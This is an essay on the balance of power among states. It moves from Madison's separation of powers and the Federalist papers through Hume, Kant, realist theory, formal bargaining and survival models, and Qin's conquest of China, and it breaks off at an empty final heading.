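# The Balance of Power Among States as a Case of Ambition Checking Ambition

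## The argument that rivals check each other, inside a state and between states

The balance of power is a central idea in the study of relations between states. Its core is the expectation that, where several states compete with no government above them, they will combine against any one that threatens to dominate the rest. Writers use the phrase to mean a distribution of power in which no state can dominate the others, a policy of seeking that distribution, or a theory that predicts it will arise, and they often shift between these meanings. Eighteenth-century statesmen mostly meant the policy, and American scholars built the theory after 1945. More recently, several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that rival AI systems would hold one another in check in much the same way.

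The balance of power among states resembles the constitutional idea of the separation of powers, under which the branches of a single government restrain each other. Both ideas assume that people and institutions seek power, and both propose setting ambitious rivals against each other. But states and branches of government operate in very different settings, and much of the safety these checks provide may come from the setting.

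### Madison's mechanism

*The Federalist* is a series of 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote in 1787 and 1788, under the shared pen name Publius, to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the proposed United States Constitution. Hamilton and Madison both claimed to have written the fifty-first essay, but the internal evidence points to Madison.

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison argued that written limits on each branch of government are not enough, so the government's internal structure has to make the branches keep one another in place. Each branch therefore needs a will of its own, which means that its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others. Applied strictly, this rule would have the people choose legislators, executive and judges through separate channels. Madison allowed an exception for judges, because the office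 demands special qualifications and because life tenure soon ends any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. He thought salaries needed the same protection, because if the legislature controlled those of the president and the judges, their independence in everything else would be nominal.

Those who run each branch need "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist encroachment by the others. The means are legal powers such as the veto. The motive comes from tying the office-holder's private interest to the rights of the office. A president who lets Congress absorb presidential powers becomes less important himself, so he will defend those powers whether or not he cares about the constitution. Madison's sentence "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition" means that officials' private interests can protect the public without any of them having to be public-spirited.

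Madison expected the legislature to predominate in a republic, so he argued for splitting it into two houses elected in different ways and for strengthening the executive. He doubted that an absolute veto was the right way to strengthen the executive, since a president might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He preferred some connection between the executive and the weaker house of the legislature, which would give that house a reason to defend the executive's rights.

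Madison made two further arguments about the country as a whole. A federal system divides power between national and state governments, and each level checks the other. A large republic also contains so many interests and sects that a majority can rarely unite for an unjust purpose. He was concerned for the weak, and wrote that where a stronger faction can easily unite and oppress a weaker one, anarchy reigns as truly as it does in a state of nature.

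Rivalry between the branches works as a check only under several conditions. The branches share a body of law, and a veto stops a bill only because Congress, the courts and the officials who would carry the bill out all accept that a vetoed bill is not law. The offices are fixed, so people can recognise an encroachment, and an office remains for a successor when its holder loses a struggle. There are also elections, which Madison ranked above rivalry. He called dependence on the people the "primary controul" on government and counted the contest between the branches among the "auxiliary precautions". No branch has a private army, since the president commands troops that Congress raises and pays for. Finally, the contest was designed. The Philadelphia convention could foresee that the legislature would be too strong and divide it in advance, whereas nobody distributed population, territory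 and wealth among the states of Europe to create a balance.

### The same ambition without a common government

Independent states lack all of these conditions in their dealings with one another. Scholars of international relations call this situation anarchy, meaning that no authority above the states can enforce agreements among them. The word does not mean disorder in this sense. Norway and Sweden have lived peacefully in anarchy since their union ended in 1905.

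*The Federalist* examines anarchy closely to show what would happen if the Constitution failed and the American states split into separate confederacies. In *The Federalist 5* (1787), John Jay, writing as Publius, granted for the sake of argument that three or four confederacies might start out equal. He argued that no human effort could keep them equal, because geography would favour one and better government another. The neighbours would regard the rising confederacy "with envy and with fear" and support whatever might weaken it. It would notice their hostility and distrust them in turn. Each confederacy would come to fear its neighbours more than distant Europe and would invite foreign fleets and armies to help, though Jay warned that these are easier to let in than to remove.

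Jay feared something close to what later theorists count on. Balancing means resisting a stronger or more threatening state by arming or by allying with others against it. Hamilton gave an American example in *The Federalist 7* (1787). Vermont had declared its independence from New York in 1777, and even states with no claim there opposed New York's attempts to recover it. New Jersey and Rhode Island warmly supported Vermont's independence. New Hampshire, Massachusetts and Connecticut did have claims, but seemed to Hamilton more interested in dismembering New York than in establishing those claims. He attributed the opposition partly to the private land grants of influential men and partly to jealousy of New York's future power. He thought the peace of the whole Confederacy might have been in danger if New York had tried force.

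Hamilton's case for expecting war among disunited states starts from the same view of human nature as *The Federalist 51*. In *The Federalist 6* (1787), he wrote that to assume such states would lack motives to fight is to forget that "men are ambitious, vindictive and rapacious." He argued that republics fight as readily as monarchies, noting that Sparta, Athens, Rome and Carthage were all republics, and that Athens and Carthage were trading ones. Commerce, he suggested, had only changed the objects of war. The American states already had reasons to quarrel. They disputed the unsettled western lands, and without the Union they would have no "umpire or common judge" to decide between them. New York taxed imports that consumers in Connecticut and New Jersey ended up paying for, and the states would have to agree on shares of a common debt. Even a common court could not easily settle such disputes.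 When a federal tribunal awarded the Wyoming Valley to Pennsylvania, Connecticut remained dissatisfied until a bargain gave it something roughly equivalent elsewhere.

In the next essay, *The Federalist 8* (1787), Hamilton describes how the fighting would change the states themselves. Populous states would at first overrun their neighbours easily, because America had neither fortresses nor regular armies. To be safe, the weaker states would then raise disciplined troops and strengthen their executives. This would give them an advantage over their larger neighbours, which would do the same to recover their position. Theorists now call such a spiral a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to be safer make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. Hamilton also observed that war increases "the executive at the expence of the legislative authority", so rivalry between states weakens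 the balance that Madison's mechanism is meant to keep inside each of them. He thought Britain had kept its liberty largely because, as an island, it could manage with a small army.

Hamilton had every reason to make disunion look dangerous in these essays, which were campaign literature, but in *The Federalist 8* he admitted that sudden conquest had become impracticable in Europe, where the rivals had long been armed and fortified. Wars there had shrunk to towns taken and retaken and battles that decided nothing. He credited standing armies and fortresses for this and did not mention alliances. On his account, European rivalry tended to stop conquest but not war, and it taught people to regard soldiers as their superiors.

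### Utrecht, Hume and Kant

By the time Hamilton wrote, European governments had been appealing to the balance of power for generations. The Peace of Utrecht, a series of treaties signed between 1713 and 1715 that ended the War of the Spanish Succession, did more than any other settlement to establish the phrase in diplomacy. France's enemies had feared hegemony, one state's power to dominate all the others in its system. Louis XIV's grandson, Philip V, had inherited the Spanish throne, and a union of the French and Spanish crowns might have given a single dynasty command of Europe. Under the treaties, Philip kept Spain and permanently renounced his claim to France. The treaty between Britain and Spain described an equal balance of power as the best foundation for lasting friendship and concord, presenting the policy as a way to keep the peace as well as to prevent domination.

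This equilibrium harmed others. The Catalans had fought for Philip's Habsburg rival with British encouragement, but Britain made peace without them. Philip's army took Barcelona in 1714, and he abolished Catalonia's institutions. Britain also obtained the *asiento*, the contract to supply enslaved Africans to Spanish America. It was also never obvious what was being balanced. In *Genealogy of the Balance of Power*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on Utrecht, Andersen concludes that supposed shifts in the balance have depended more on how people used the concept than on any material or territorial measure of power alone.

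A generation later, in *Of the Balance of Power* (1752), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked whether the idea of a balance of power was modern or only the phrase, and found the practice all over ancient Greece. When Thebes and Sparta competed for supremacy, the Athenians always joined the "lighter scale". They backed Thebes until it crushed Sparta at Leuctra, then immediately switched to Sparta. Any leading Greek state could expect a confederacy to form against it, often including its former allies, however moderately it behaved.

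Rome was the awkward case for this argument, because no general coalition ever formed against it and it subdued its neighbours one after another. Hume blamed the rulers of the day. Philip V of Macedon stayed neutral in the war between Rome and Carthage until he saw Hannibal's victories, and then allied himself with the apparent winner. Theorists call this bandwagoning, which means joining the stronger or more threatening side instead of resisting it. Massinissa, a Numidian king, helped Rome against Carthage when a treaty between the two African powers could have shut Rome out of Africa. In Hume's account, only Hiero of Syracuse understood the balance of power. Though an ally of Rome, he sent help to Carthage, because nothing would restrain Rome once Carthage fell. Hume therefore saw the balance of power as a wise policy that rulers could and did neglect, and he thought the rulers of his own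 time followed it little better.

Hume also thought that Britain carried its resistance to France too far. He believed it could have had the 1697 peace of Ryswick in 1692, the terms of Utrecht in 1708, and the 1748 terms of Aix-la-Chapelle in 1743. He blamed Britain's own vehemence for more than half of its wars with France and all of its public debt. Its allies counted on British strength and refused reasonable terms because they expected to fight at British expense. This comes close to buck-passing, or leaving another state to resist a threat. A plainer case is Stalin's pact with Hitler in August 1939, which left Britain and France to face Germany. Hume gave another reason for moderation. He argued that very large monarchies decay from within because their nobles will not serve on remote frontiers and the mercenaries who replace them turn against the throne. If he was right, some bids for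 hegemony would fail even without resistance from rivals.

Immanuel Kant rejected the idea in *On the Common Saying* (1793), calling a lasting universal peace through the European balance "a mere fantasy". He compared it to a house in a story of Swift's, built in such perfect accord with the laws of equilibrium that it fell down when a sparrow landed on it. He argued that arming for defence can never stop, that it often makes peace more oppressive than war, and that no peace lasts long enough for savings to catch up with the cost of the next war. The only remedy he saw was public law backed by a power to which every state must submit, on the model of the law within a state. He recognised that a world government might become the worst despotism of all, and for that case he proposed a federation under a commonly agreed law of nations.

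Soon afterwards, in *Perpetual Peace*, Kant wrote more warmly of a peace that rests on the balance of the powers and "their most vigorous competition", as opposed to the graveyard peace of despotism. The two passages can be reconciled, because the later one describes competition among peoples whom growing culture is already leading to agree on principles. In both works Kant treats the balance as insufficient on its own, as Hamilton does.

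### Morgenthau, Waltz and Mearsheimer

Modern realism is a family of theories that treat international politics as a struggle for power or security, which anarchy makes hard to escape. Three books mark its main stages, and they give considerably different explanations of why balances form.

Hans Morgenthau, a German-born lawyer who taught at the University of Chicago, published *Politics Among Nations* in 1948. He traced the struggle for power to human nature: people want to dominate one another, and the states they lead behave accordingly. When several states pursue power, the result is a balance and policies to preserve it. Morgenthau cited the American separation of powers as a domestic version of this balance, but he pointed out that it operates inside an integrated society, under a central government that keeps the contest within bounds. Between states, the policy has a basic defect,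 because nobody can measure power reliably. National morale, the quality of generals and the loyalty of allies all count, but they can be judged only in war. A government that aims at bare equality may have miscalculated, so it aims at a margin of superiority, and so do its rivals. Morgenthau believed that the European balance had worked as well as it did because rulers shared a moral and political culture that limited what they would do to one another.

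Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) explains balances of power without relying on human nature or skilful statesmen. It assumes only an anarchic order and units that wish to survive. Because each state must look after itself, it responds to a dangerous concentration of power by building up its own strength or finding allies. States that fail to do so suffer for it, and the rest learn from them. Balances therefore form whether or not anyone wants them. Waltz took the model from economics, where firms that each pursue profit drive prices down although no firm intends it. He did not expect states to bandwagon, or join the stronger side. The losers of a party leadership contest rally to the winner because they can share in the victory and their survival is not at stake, but weaker states that are free to choose join the other side because the leading state threatens them.

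Waltz predicted that a broken balance of power will eventually return, not that an existing balance will last. Because he gave no date, the prediction is hard to refute, even with a long period of dominance like Rome's.

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer accepted anarchy as the starting point and concluded that great powers look for chances to gain on their rivals until the others' resistance stops them. They all have some capacity to attack, and none can be certain of another's intentions, so the safest position is to be the hegemon. Waltz had argued that states seek only enough power to keep their position, because a state that gains too much power provokes a coalition against itself. Mearsheimer replied that coalitions are often slow and inefficient, that threatened states prefer to leave others to confront an aggressor, which gives it openings, and that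 states that start wars win them more often than not. He thought oceans put global hegemony practically out of reach, but that a state could dominate its own region, as the United States did in the Western Hemisphere.

The three also disagreed about polarity, the number of leading powers in a system. Europe before 1914 was multipolar, with five or six great powers; the Cold War was bipolar; and after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the system was unipolar, with the United States as its only leading power. Morgenthau regretted the end of the multipolar world, in which a state considering aggression could never be sure who would join the other side. Waltz thought two powers safer than many, since each superpower has to watch the other and can't leave that task to anyone else. Mearsheimer also ranked bipolar systems as the least prone to war.

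Other realists doubted that power alone sets off balancing. Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, which depend on distance, offensive forces and apparent intentions as well as power. This helps explain why Western Europe sided with the United States, the stronger superpower, against the Soviet Union next door. In a 1994 article, Randall Schweller drew attention to states that join the stronger side for a share of the spoils, as Italy did in 1940. If such states are common, balancing is less automatic than Waltz claimed.

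### Three separate claims

People who say that rivals check each other may mean that rivalry prevents hegemony, that it keeps the peace, or that it protects the weak. These claims are independent, since a coalition can stop a would-be conqueror by fighting an enormous war, and great powers can keep the peace by dividing a weaker neighbour between them.

Realists differ in how confidently they claim that rivalry prevents hegemony. Waltz treated the claim as close to a law, though one that allows for long interruptions. Morgenthau thought that balancing had preserved the state system, but that some states had been eliminated in the process. Mearsheimer expected great powers to resist a bid for regional hegemony but not always to succeed. The claim has limits even on its own terms. Formal models of rivalry, in which the outcome depends on how the players' resources add up, make those limits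 more exact.

The diplomats at Utrecht claimed that rivalry keeps the peace, but realists do not generally make that claim. Morgenthau regarded war as a normal instrument of balancing, and preventive war (a war begun now because the attacker expects to be relatively weaker later) as a natural outgrowth of balancing. Waltz held that war may break out among states at any time because each decides for itself when to use force. Some of the confusion comes from the word "stability". In Waltz's 1979 book, a system is stable if it remains anarchic and the number of its principal powers does not change much, so a very bloody century can be a stable one. Waltz and Mearsheimer do claim, more narrowly, that great powers fight each other less under bipolarity and when they have nuclear weapons.

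Madison claimed that the weak would be protected in a large republic with a common government. Realist theory does not include that claim. Waltz built his theory around the great powers because they set the conditions for everyone else. He remarked that few states die, but his theory does not guarantee any state's survival. Morgenthau came closest, writing that small nations have owed their independence to the balance of power, to the protection of one preponderant power, or to having little that an imperial power would want. By that reasoning, the balance protects a small country only while conquering it would strengthen one rival at another's expense. The country loses that protection if the rivals can agree to divide it equally.

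## A formal model of which states survive among rivals

In a very simple imaginary world, we can work out exactly when rivals will protect a small country and when they will divide it. The political scientists Niou and Ordeshook (1986) described such a world in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* and restated the model a year later in an article on preventive war. They thought earlier attempts to model the balance of power mathematically had achieved little. In their model, leaders want more resources but put their country's survival first, and before entering any war or alliance they think through the later contests it would lead to.

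### Essential and inessential states

Each state in the model holds a share of a fixed stock of resources, and that share measures both its wealth and its strength in war. Any coalition with more than half of the total can defeat everyone else and take all they have. Only worry about what happens afterwards restrains the winners. Suppose three states hold 100 units each and two of them destroy the third. If they divide its resources evenly, each has 150 and neither can beat the other. If one takes slightly more, it holds more than half and can destroy its former partner. A state that looks ahead will therefore refuse to join any attack that would leave another state with more than half.

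Niou and Ordeshook distinguish two kinds of stability. A world has system stability if every state survives, and resource stability if every state also keeps exactly what it has. A state's survival depends on whether it is essential, meaning that it belongs to at least one coalition that wins with all its members but would lose if any one of them left. Niou and Ordeshook prove that a world has system stability if and only if every state is essential.

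Any winning coalition that includes an inessential state would still win without it, because otherwise one could strip that coalition down to a smaller winning coalition in which the state was indispensable. So any alliance strong enough to protect an inessential state doesn't need its help, and the other members can gain by dividing its resources among themselves. An essential state has partners who can't win without it, so it has something to offer them when other states threaten it.

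Resource stability is much rarer. Shares stay fixed only if one state holds exactly half of the total. No other state will help it gain more, because it could then take everything. If it attacked with a partner, it would have to leave all the spoils to the partner, so it has no reason to attack. The others hold the remaining half, which is not enough to defeat it, and they need every member to match it.

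Niou and Ordeshook give an example of five states with 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units. The total is 300, so a coalition needs more than 150 to win. The largest state reaches that with any one of the others, which makes all five essential. If the largest state and one of the states with 50 threaten the other state with 50, the partner will not accept a division that takes the largest state above 150, so the largest state can gain at most 30 from the war. The threatened state can hand over 30 units instead, leaving shares of 150, 20, 50, 40 and 40. The largest state then has all it could have won by fighting, and with exactly half of the total it can gain no more. The threatened state has lost three-fifths of its resources but still exists. System stability is therefore a weak guarantee, since a state that has given up most of its territory still counts as surviving.

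Some states do not have even that guarantee. Take four states with 120, 110, 60 and 10 units, which also add up to 300. Any two of the three larger states make a majority. The smallest state can't turn any losing combination into a winning one, since it makes only 130 with the largest, 120 with the second and 70 with the third. It therefore belongs to no minimal winning coalition, and no other state needs its help to survive. It can't save itself by giving up units either, because all 10 would bring the largest state only to 130, short of the 150 at which the shares would stop moving. However the three larger states divide it, none of them will have more than 130 afterwards, so none has a reason to object on grounds of its own security. Poland was arguably in this position among Russia, Prussia and Austria in the late eighteenth century.

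Size alone does not decide which states survive. If the two largest states held 145 and 85 instead of 120 and 110, the state with 10 units would be essential. The largest state could then win with its help, and the two middle states, with exactly 145 between them, would need it to outweigh the largest. The small state could give the largest state 5 units, bringing it to 150, and survive with the other 5. Its safety would depend entirely on how evenly matched its larger neighbours were, which it can't control.

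When there are only two states, the theorem implies that the smaller one disappears unless they are exactly equal. The larger has a majority on its own, which makes the smaller inessential. Waltz, who preferred two great powers to many, expected each to respond to the other mainly by building up its own strength. The model excludes that response because it fixes the stock of resources.

### Growth and the motive for preventive war

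Niou and Ordeshook also considered states whose resources grow. If every state grows at the same rate, shares do not change and neither does any state's safety. Unequal growth can change both. In their example, four states hold 120, 80, 60 and 40 units. All four are essential, since the largest can win with any one of the others and the three smaller states can win together, with 180 units against 120.

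Suppose that only the largest state is growing. Once it passes 180 units, it will be stronger than the other three combined and can destroy them all. The three can defeat it only before then, so they have a motive for preventive war. All three must fight, because they need more than 150 units to win and no two of them have more than 140 together. States that look ahead would see that buck-passing, or leaving the fighting to others, would be fatal.

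The growing state could try to break up the coalition by inviting the state with 40 units to join it in dividing the others, since together they would have 160. But the smaller partner would eventually face a stronger and still growing neighbour alone. A threatened state also cannot make itself safe by ceding enough units to bring the largest state to exactly half of the total, because a growing state would then pass half. German leaders reasoned similarly about Russian growth before 1914, though the alliances of the time were far more complicated.

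This gives the three smaller states a motive, but it does not explain a war. The growing state also knows it would lose now, so it has a strong reason to offer its neighbours concessions large enough to stop them from attacking.

### Why a settlement can fail

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that most explanations of war overlook the possibility of a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. War destroys lives and property, so both sides would have been better off accepting the eventual outcome without fighting. Explaining why rational leaders fight therefore requires showing why they could not find such a settlement, as well as why each side expected to gain from war. Fearon's criticism applies to the realist argument that wars occur because nothing prevents them, since the freedom to use force does not explain why states would choose a destructive way to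 settle a dispute when a less destructive one is available.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) contains a model in which two states, A and B, divide a territory worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, but the fighting destroys a fraction of its value. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning and war destroys one-fifth of the value, A expects 0.48 from war (0.6 × 0.8) and B expects 0.32 (0.4 × 0.8). These add up to 0.8, so any division that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 is better for both than war. If A currently holds only 0.3 of the territory, it would rather fight than accept the existing division. But B can offer A 0.48 and keep 0.52, well above the 0.32 that B expects from fighting. As long as war destroys some value and both sides know the odds and the losses, B prefers to make the concession, however large it has to be.

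Fearon identified two main reasons why states might still fail to settle. One is private information combined with a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose B does not know whether A's chance of winning is 50 or 70 per cent. If it is 50, A will accept 0.40, and if it is 70, A will fight if offered less than 0.56. B can ensure peace by offering 0.56 and keeping 0.44. But if B thinks 50 per cent is three times as likely as 70, offering 0.40 brings it 0.51 on average, despite a one in four chance of war. A can't solve the problem by announcing its strength, because a weak A would also claim to be strong to get the larger offer.

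The other reason is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some agreement to war, but at least one of them would have an incentive to break it later. Fearon argued that preventive war comes from this problem rather than from differences in growth as such. A rising state can offer generous terms now, but under anarchy it can't bind itself to honour them when it is stronger.

Powell concluded that a large and rapid shift in power is what matters, and an invented example shows why. Suppose B is declining. Today it would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war that destroyed one-fifth of the territory's value, so it expects 0.56 of that value from fighting now. If it waits, its chance will fall to 30 per cent, and A will then never concede more than the 0.24 B could expect from war. Until then, the most A can offer B is the whole territory. If that period accounts for a tenth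 of the territory's total value, B gets 0.1 plus nine-tenths of 0.24, or about 0.32. This is far less than 0.56, so B attacks, although both sides would have preferred a lasting compromise. If B's chance of winning were to fall only to 65 per cent, A could offer up to about 0.57, just enough to keep the peace.

The same problem can arise without any underlying growth. When a dispute concerns something that itself confers strength, such as the fortified borderlands of Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967, each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. A large first-strike advantage has a similar effect, since neither side can trust the other not to attack first. Powell added that, even when power is not shifting, a state may prefer to fight if arming against a threat year after year costs more than trying to remove it.

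Fearon mentioned a third explanation, that some things can't be divided, such as which prince sits on the throne of Spain. He found it less convincing, because states can usually make side payments, link the dispute to other issues or take turns. Powell treated such cases as commitment problems too. Because fighting has costs, there must be an agreement that both sides prefer to war, even about something indivisible, but the states can't commit themselves to keeping it.

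How much each explanation accounts for is a matter of judgement about particular wars. Powell thought theorists had relied too heavily on private information. Private information explains long wars poorly, since after a few years of fighting the opponents know each other's strength fairly well. It also explains 1939 poorly. Britain was uncertain about Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s, but it became more willing to fight as it learned more. Shortly before the war Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

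### Is equal power safer than preponderance?

Scholars have long disagreed about whether war is less likely when two states are equally strong or when one is clearly stronger, a condition called preponderance. Both views are plausible, because a weaker state is more likely to give in to any particular demand, but the stronger state will also demand more of it. The statistical evidence had not settled the matter by the mid-1990s. Siverson and Tennefoss found equality more peaceful, while Kim and Moul found preponderance more peaceful. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found that equality was safer in the nineteenth century and preponderance in the twentieth.

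Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996), which lists these studies, uses a bargaining model to weigh the two effects against each other. Two states take turns proposing a division of territory, and after each offer the other state can accept, make a counteroffer or attack. Both know the distribution of power, *p*, which is one state's chance of winning a war, but neither knows how costly war would be for the other. Without that uncertainty, the model produces no war, whatever the distribution of power.

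The result is that what matters is the gap between power and possessions. Let *q* be the share of the territory that the first state already holds. If *p* and *q* are equal, neither state can expect to gain enough from war to cover its costs, and the probability of war is zero. If they differ, the state that holds less than its strength would win becomes potentially dissatisfied, and the other has to decide how much to offer it. A larger offer makes an attack less likely but costs more, so the satisfied state usually accepts some risk. When both states have no preference for gambling and each thinks the other's costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and the value of the whole territory, Powell's formula for the probability of war is

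|*p* − *q*| − |*p* − *q*|²

up to a gap of one-half. Beyond that the probability stays at one in four, a ceiling that depends on the assumption about costs.

Two equally strong states that each hold half of the territory will therefore not fight. If one of them instead holds 80 per cent, the gap is 0.3 and the chance of war is 21 per cent. If one state has an 80 per cent chance of winning and already holds 80 per cent of the territory, the probability of war is again zero, even though power is very unequal. Equal power is safest only where the territory is also equally divided. Preponderance is no safer in general, and in the model the risk of war tends to be greatest when one side is much stronger than its share of the territory would suggest.

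The result that war is least likely when power matches possessions holds for any beliefs about costs, provided the states are not attracted to risk for its own sake. Powell suggested that the statistical studies may have disagreed because they compared distributions of power without accounting for who held what. He had no good way to measure satisfaction with the status quo, so this remained a conjecture. The rules of bargaining also matter. In an earlier model of Fearon's, where one state presents the other with a fait accompli that it must accept or fight, the probability of war did not depend on the distribution of power.

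Powell's model covers only two states, whose strength doesn't change, so it can't show whether third parties would join a coalition or how they would respond to a rising power. It does show that a balance of power, meaning an equal distribution, does not guarantee peace. A rising state may be most dangerous when it has caught up with a rival but still holds a much smaller share of what they dispute.

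### What the results depend on

Niou and Ordeshook's guarantee of survival requires every state to know the others' strength exactly. In the five-state example, the threatened state has to hand over 30 units. If it mistakenly gave the largest state 35, that state would have 155 and could destroy all the others. Morgenthau's complaint that nobody can measure power reliably is therefore a serious problem for the model, because in its safest distribution, one more unit would let the largest state destroy the rest.

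The model also assumes that states can transfer resources instantly and that each unit adds as much to the receiver's strength as it takes from the giver's. Territory rarely works like this, since a new province may resist its new rulers or take years to produce revenue and soldiers. Real cases lie somewhere between this model and Powell's 1996 model, which assumes that gaining territory adds nothing to a state's strength and so leaves out the fear that one concession will lead to another.

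In Niou and Ordeshook's model, the winners of a war lose no resources. If conquering the state with 10 units used up more than 10 of their own, they would probably leave it alone. Mountains, distance or a determined population can therefore protect a country that no rival needs. The losses of war can also weaken the protection of larger states, since allies may hesitate to accept them for a rescue. In *The Geographical Imperatives of the Balance of Power in 3-Country Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1987) allowed geography to affect how well states attack and defend, and found that in a stable system only particular countries can act as balancer, as Britain did in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

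Wagner's (1986) rival model, in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, gives more weight to the order of moves. States move in sequence, and no outside authority enforces agreements. When two states attack a third, the victim can concentrate on one of them while the other takes the victim's resources unopposed. As the unopposed attacker approaches half of all resources, the victim and the other attacker both have reason to turn against it. The victim survives because its enemies can't trust each other to share the gains.

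Wagner's model differs from Niou and Ordeshook's on whether anyone can interrupt a transfer. If the victim can quickly give the unopposed attacker enough to reach exactly half, it loses less than it would in a war, and the other attacker cannot stop the transfer. If the other attacker has time to make a counteroffer before the transfer is complete, it will join the victim against the state that tried to profit. Wagner acknowledged that Powell and Niou had each pointed out to him the possibility of a quick transfer.

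Wagner found that systems of two, three, four or five states could all be stable, and that three was, in a well-defined sense, the most stable number. There was always at least one distribution of power that produced peace as well as survival, and the more stable of these distributions were unequal. Powell also concluded that an equal distribution of power is not especially safe, though he reached that conclusion in a different way.

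Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, later rebuilt their argument as a sequence of moves without enforceable agreements. They concluded that there is at least one world, though an abstract one, "in which anarchy yields stability". The working paper for that article, *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990), compares this world to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. Their result shows that rivalry alone can preserve every state under some conditions, but not that those conditions are common.

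Wagner also concluded that a greater ability to make binding agreements may make the system less stable, contrary to the usual hope that better cooperation will make states safer. If two attackers could rely on each other to divide a victim as agreed, they would lose one of their main reasons for sparing it.

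## Qin's conquest of China and how often rivals have stopped a conqueror

Ancient China had rival states for more than four hundred years, until one of them, Qin, conquered all the others. Waltz cited these states as evidence that competition works in much the same way everywhere. They armed, allied and fought as European states did, but that similarity doesn't explain why their rivalry ended in conquest. Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, compared China between 656 and 221 BC with Europe between 1495 and 1815, and asked why similar rivalries produced a single empire in China and a lasting group of states in Europe.

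For about three centuries, balancing worked in China. The southern state of Chu pushed north in the seventh century BC, and an alliance led by Qi stopped it in 656. Jin stopped it again in 632, and the two camps fought for most of a century before making peace in 546. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506, overreached, and fell to its neighbour Yue in 473. Jin then split into Han, Wei and Zhao. Wei became the strongest state early in the Warring States period, but when it attacked Zhao and then Han, Qi intervened and defeated it both times.

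None of this kept the peace or protected small states. Hui counts 256 wars involving at least one great power in those 435 years, more than one every two years. Chu attacked the small state of Zheng repeatedly in the 650s BC, and Zhao later annexed the medium-sized state of Zhongshan while the great powers were busy with one another.

### How a weak state became the strongest

Qin lay in the far west and was weaker than the other great powers for most of this time. Between 419 and 385 BC, it lost strategic land on the west bank of the Yellow River to Wei. In 356 BC, its ruler, guided by the minister Shang Yang, began reforms, many of them borrowed from Wei. Other states had tried similar measures, but Qin applied them more thoroughly.

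Qin's government removed the nobility from the administration and appointed officials on merit. It set up a hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages that reached individual households. Because it now knew who lived where, it could give land to every registered man, tax almost everything he produced above subsistence, and conscript him. One historian estimates that the state took nearly two-thirds of a household's output, although nobody has systematically worked out the total burden. Soldiers who won received land, honours and servants, while those who deserted, surrendered or lost faced torture or death. Conquest replaced the resources it used, because new territory supplied land for rewards and more households to tax and conscript.

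Hui calls such measures self-strengthening reforms and treats them as the main reason Qin succeeded. Qin started only 11 of the 161 great-power wars between 656 and 357 BC, but 51 of the 95 between 356 and 221 BC. To make it easier to fight far from home, it took nearby land first and used it as a base for the next campaign. Its early claim that it only wanted to recover its old place among the great powers was fairly believable because it had recently been so weak.

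### Why the alliances against Qin failed

In the 330s and 320s BC, diplomats began to promote *hezong*, an alliance of the weaker states against the strongest. Qin answered with *lianheng*, breaking up such alliances by dealing with their members one at a time. It won 47 of its 51 wars of expansion, and its rivals responded with alliances only eight times. Qin defeated or dissolved five of these alliances, and the three that beat it did no lasting damage.

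The other six powers, Chu, Han, Qi, Wei, Yan and Zhao, had their own ambitions. Of the 95 great-power wars after 356 BC, they fought 27 among themselves, and Qin often attacked during these wars. The diplomat Zhang Yi told Qin's king that an alliance of rival states would not work, since even brothers fight over money.

For a long time Qin's rivals had no clear answer to which state they should resist. Qi was stronger than Qin until about 288 BC. Qin turned the enthusiasm for alliances against Qi, and a coalition crushed Qi in 284. The coalition brought down a leading state, as balance-of-power theory predicts, but this removed the rival best placed to stop Qin. Han and Wei had already lost their best troops fighting Qin in 293. In 279 Qin seized the western half of Chu, after making peace with Zhao to avoid a war on two fronts. Zhao had an excellent new cavalry force and could see the danger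 by then, but it agreed to the peace and fought Qin only when Qin attacked it in 262.

Qin also made separate offers that its targets should probably have refused. In 312 BC, Qi and Chu were allied, and each was stronger than Qin. Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory to leave the alliance. (A *li* is about half a kilometre, and historians disagree about whether the figure measured area or length.) Chu broke with Qi, and Qin handed over 6 *li*. Chu's furious king launched two badly planned attacks, lost both, and gave up 600 *li* and two cities, while Qi did not intervene. This is Fearon's commitment problem, but here it favoured the aggressor because Chu believed the promise.

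Qin used bribery to remove generals it could not beat. After two years of stalemate against Zhao, it bribed officials at Zhao's court to have the able commander dismissed, and Zhao suffered a crushing defeat in 260 BC. In 247 an alliance under a single Wei general drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin then paid people to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, the alliance dissolved, and no effective alliance formed after that. Many of these stories come from collections of diplomats' speeches and from later histories, so the evidence is stronger for the wars and the loss of territory than for the reported conversations.

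In Niou and Ordeshook's model, far-sighted leaders would have attacked Qin together before it grew too strong, but China's rulers mostly pursued the next piece of territory. By 257 BC Qin held about half the land in the system, and its six rivals together could no longer match it. The philosopher Han Fei, who lived through these decades, argued that a state siding with Qin would lose its land bit by bit until nothing remained, while one siding with its neighbours would exhaust itself rescuing states that were about to fall anyway. Hui doubts that the outcome was already certain in 257, because the alliance of 247 came close to halting Qin.

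In 236 BC Qin's adviser Li Si urged King Zheng to stop expanding piecemeal and conquer the other states quickly, before they recovered and allied again. Qin took Han in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221, bribing officials to prevent a last-minute alliance. Its rivals had built fairly centralised administrations of their own, which made it easier for Qin to absorb them as new prefectures and counties. After the conquest, Zheng declared himself the First Emperor.

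### What the conquest cost

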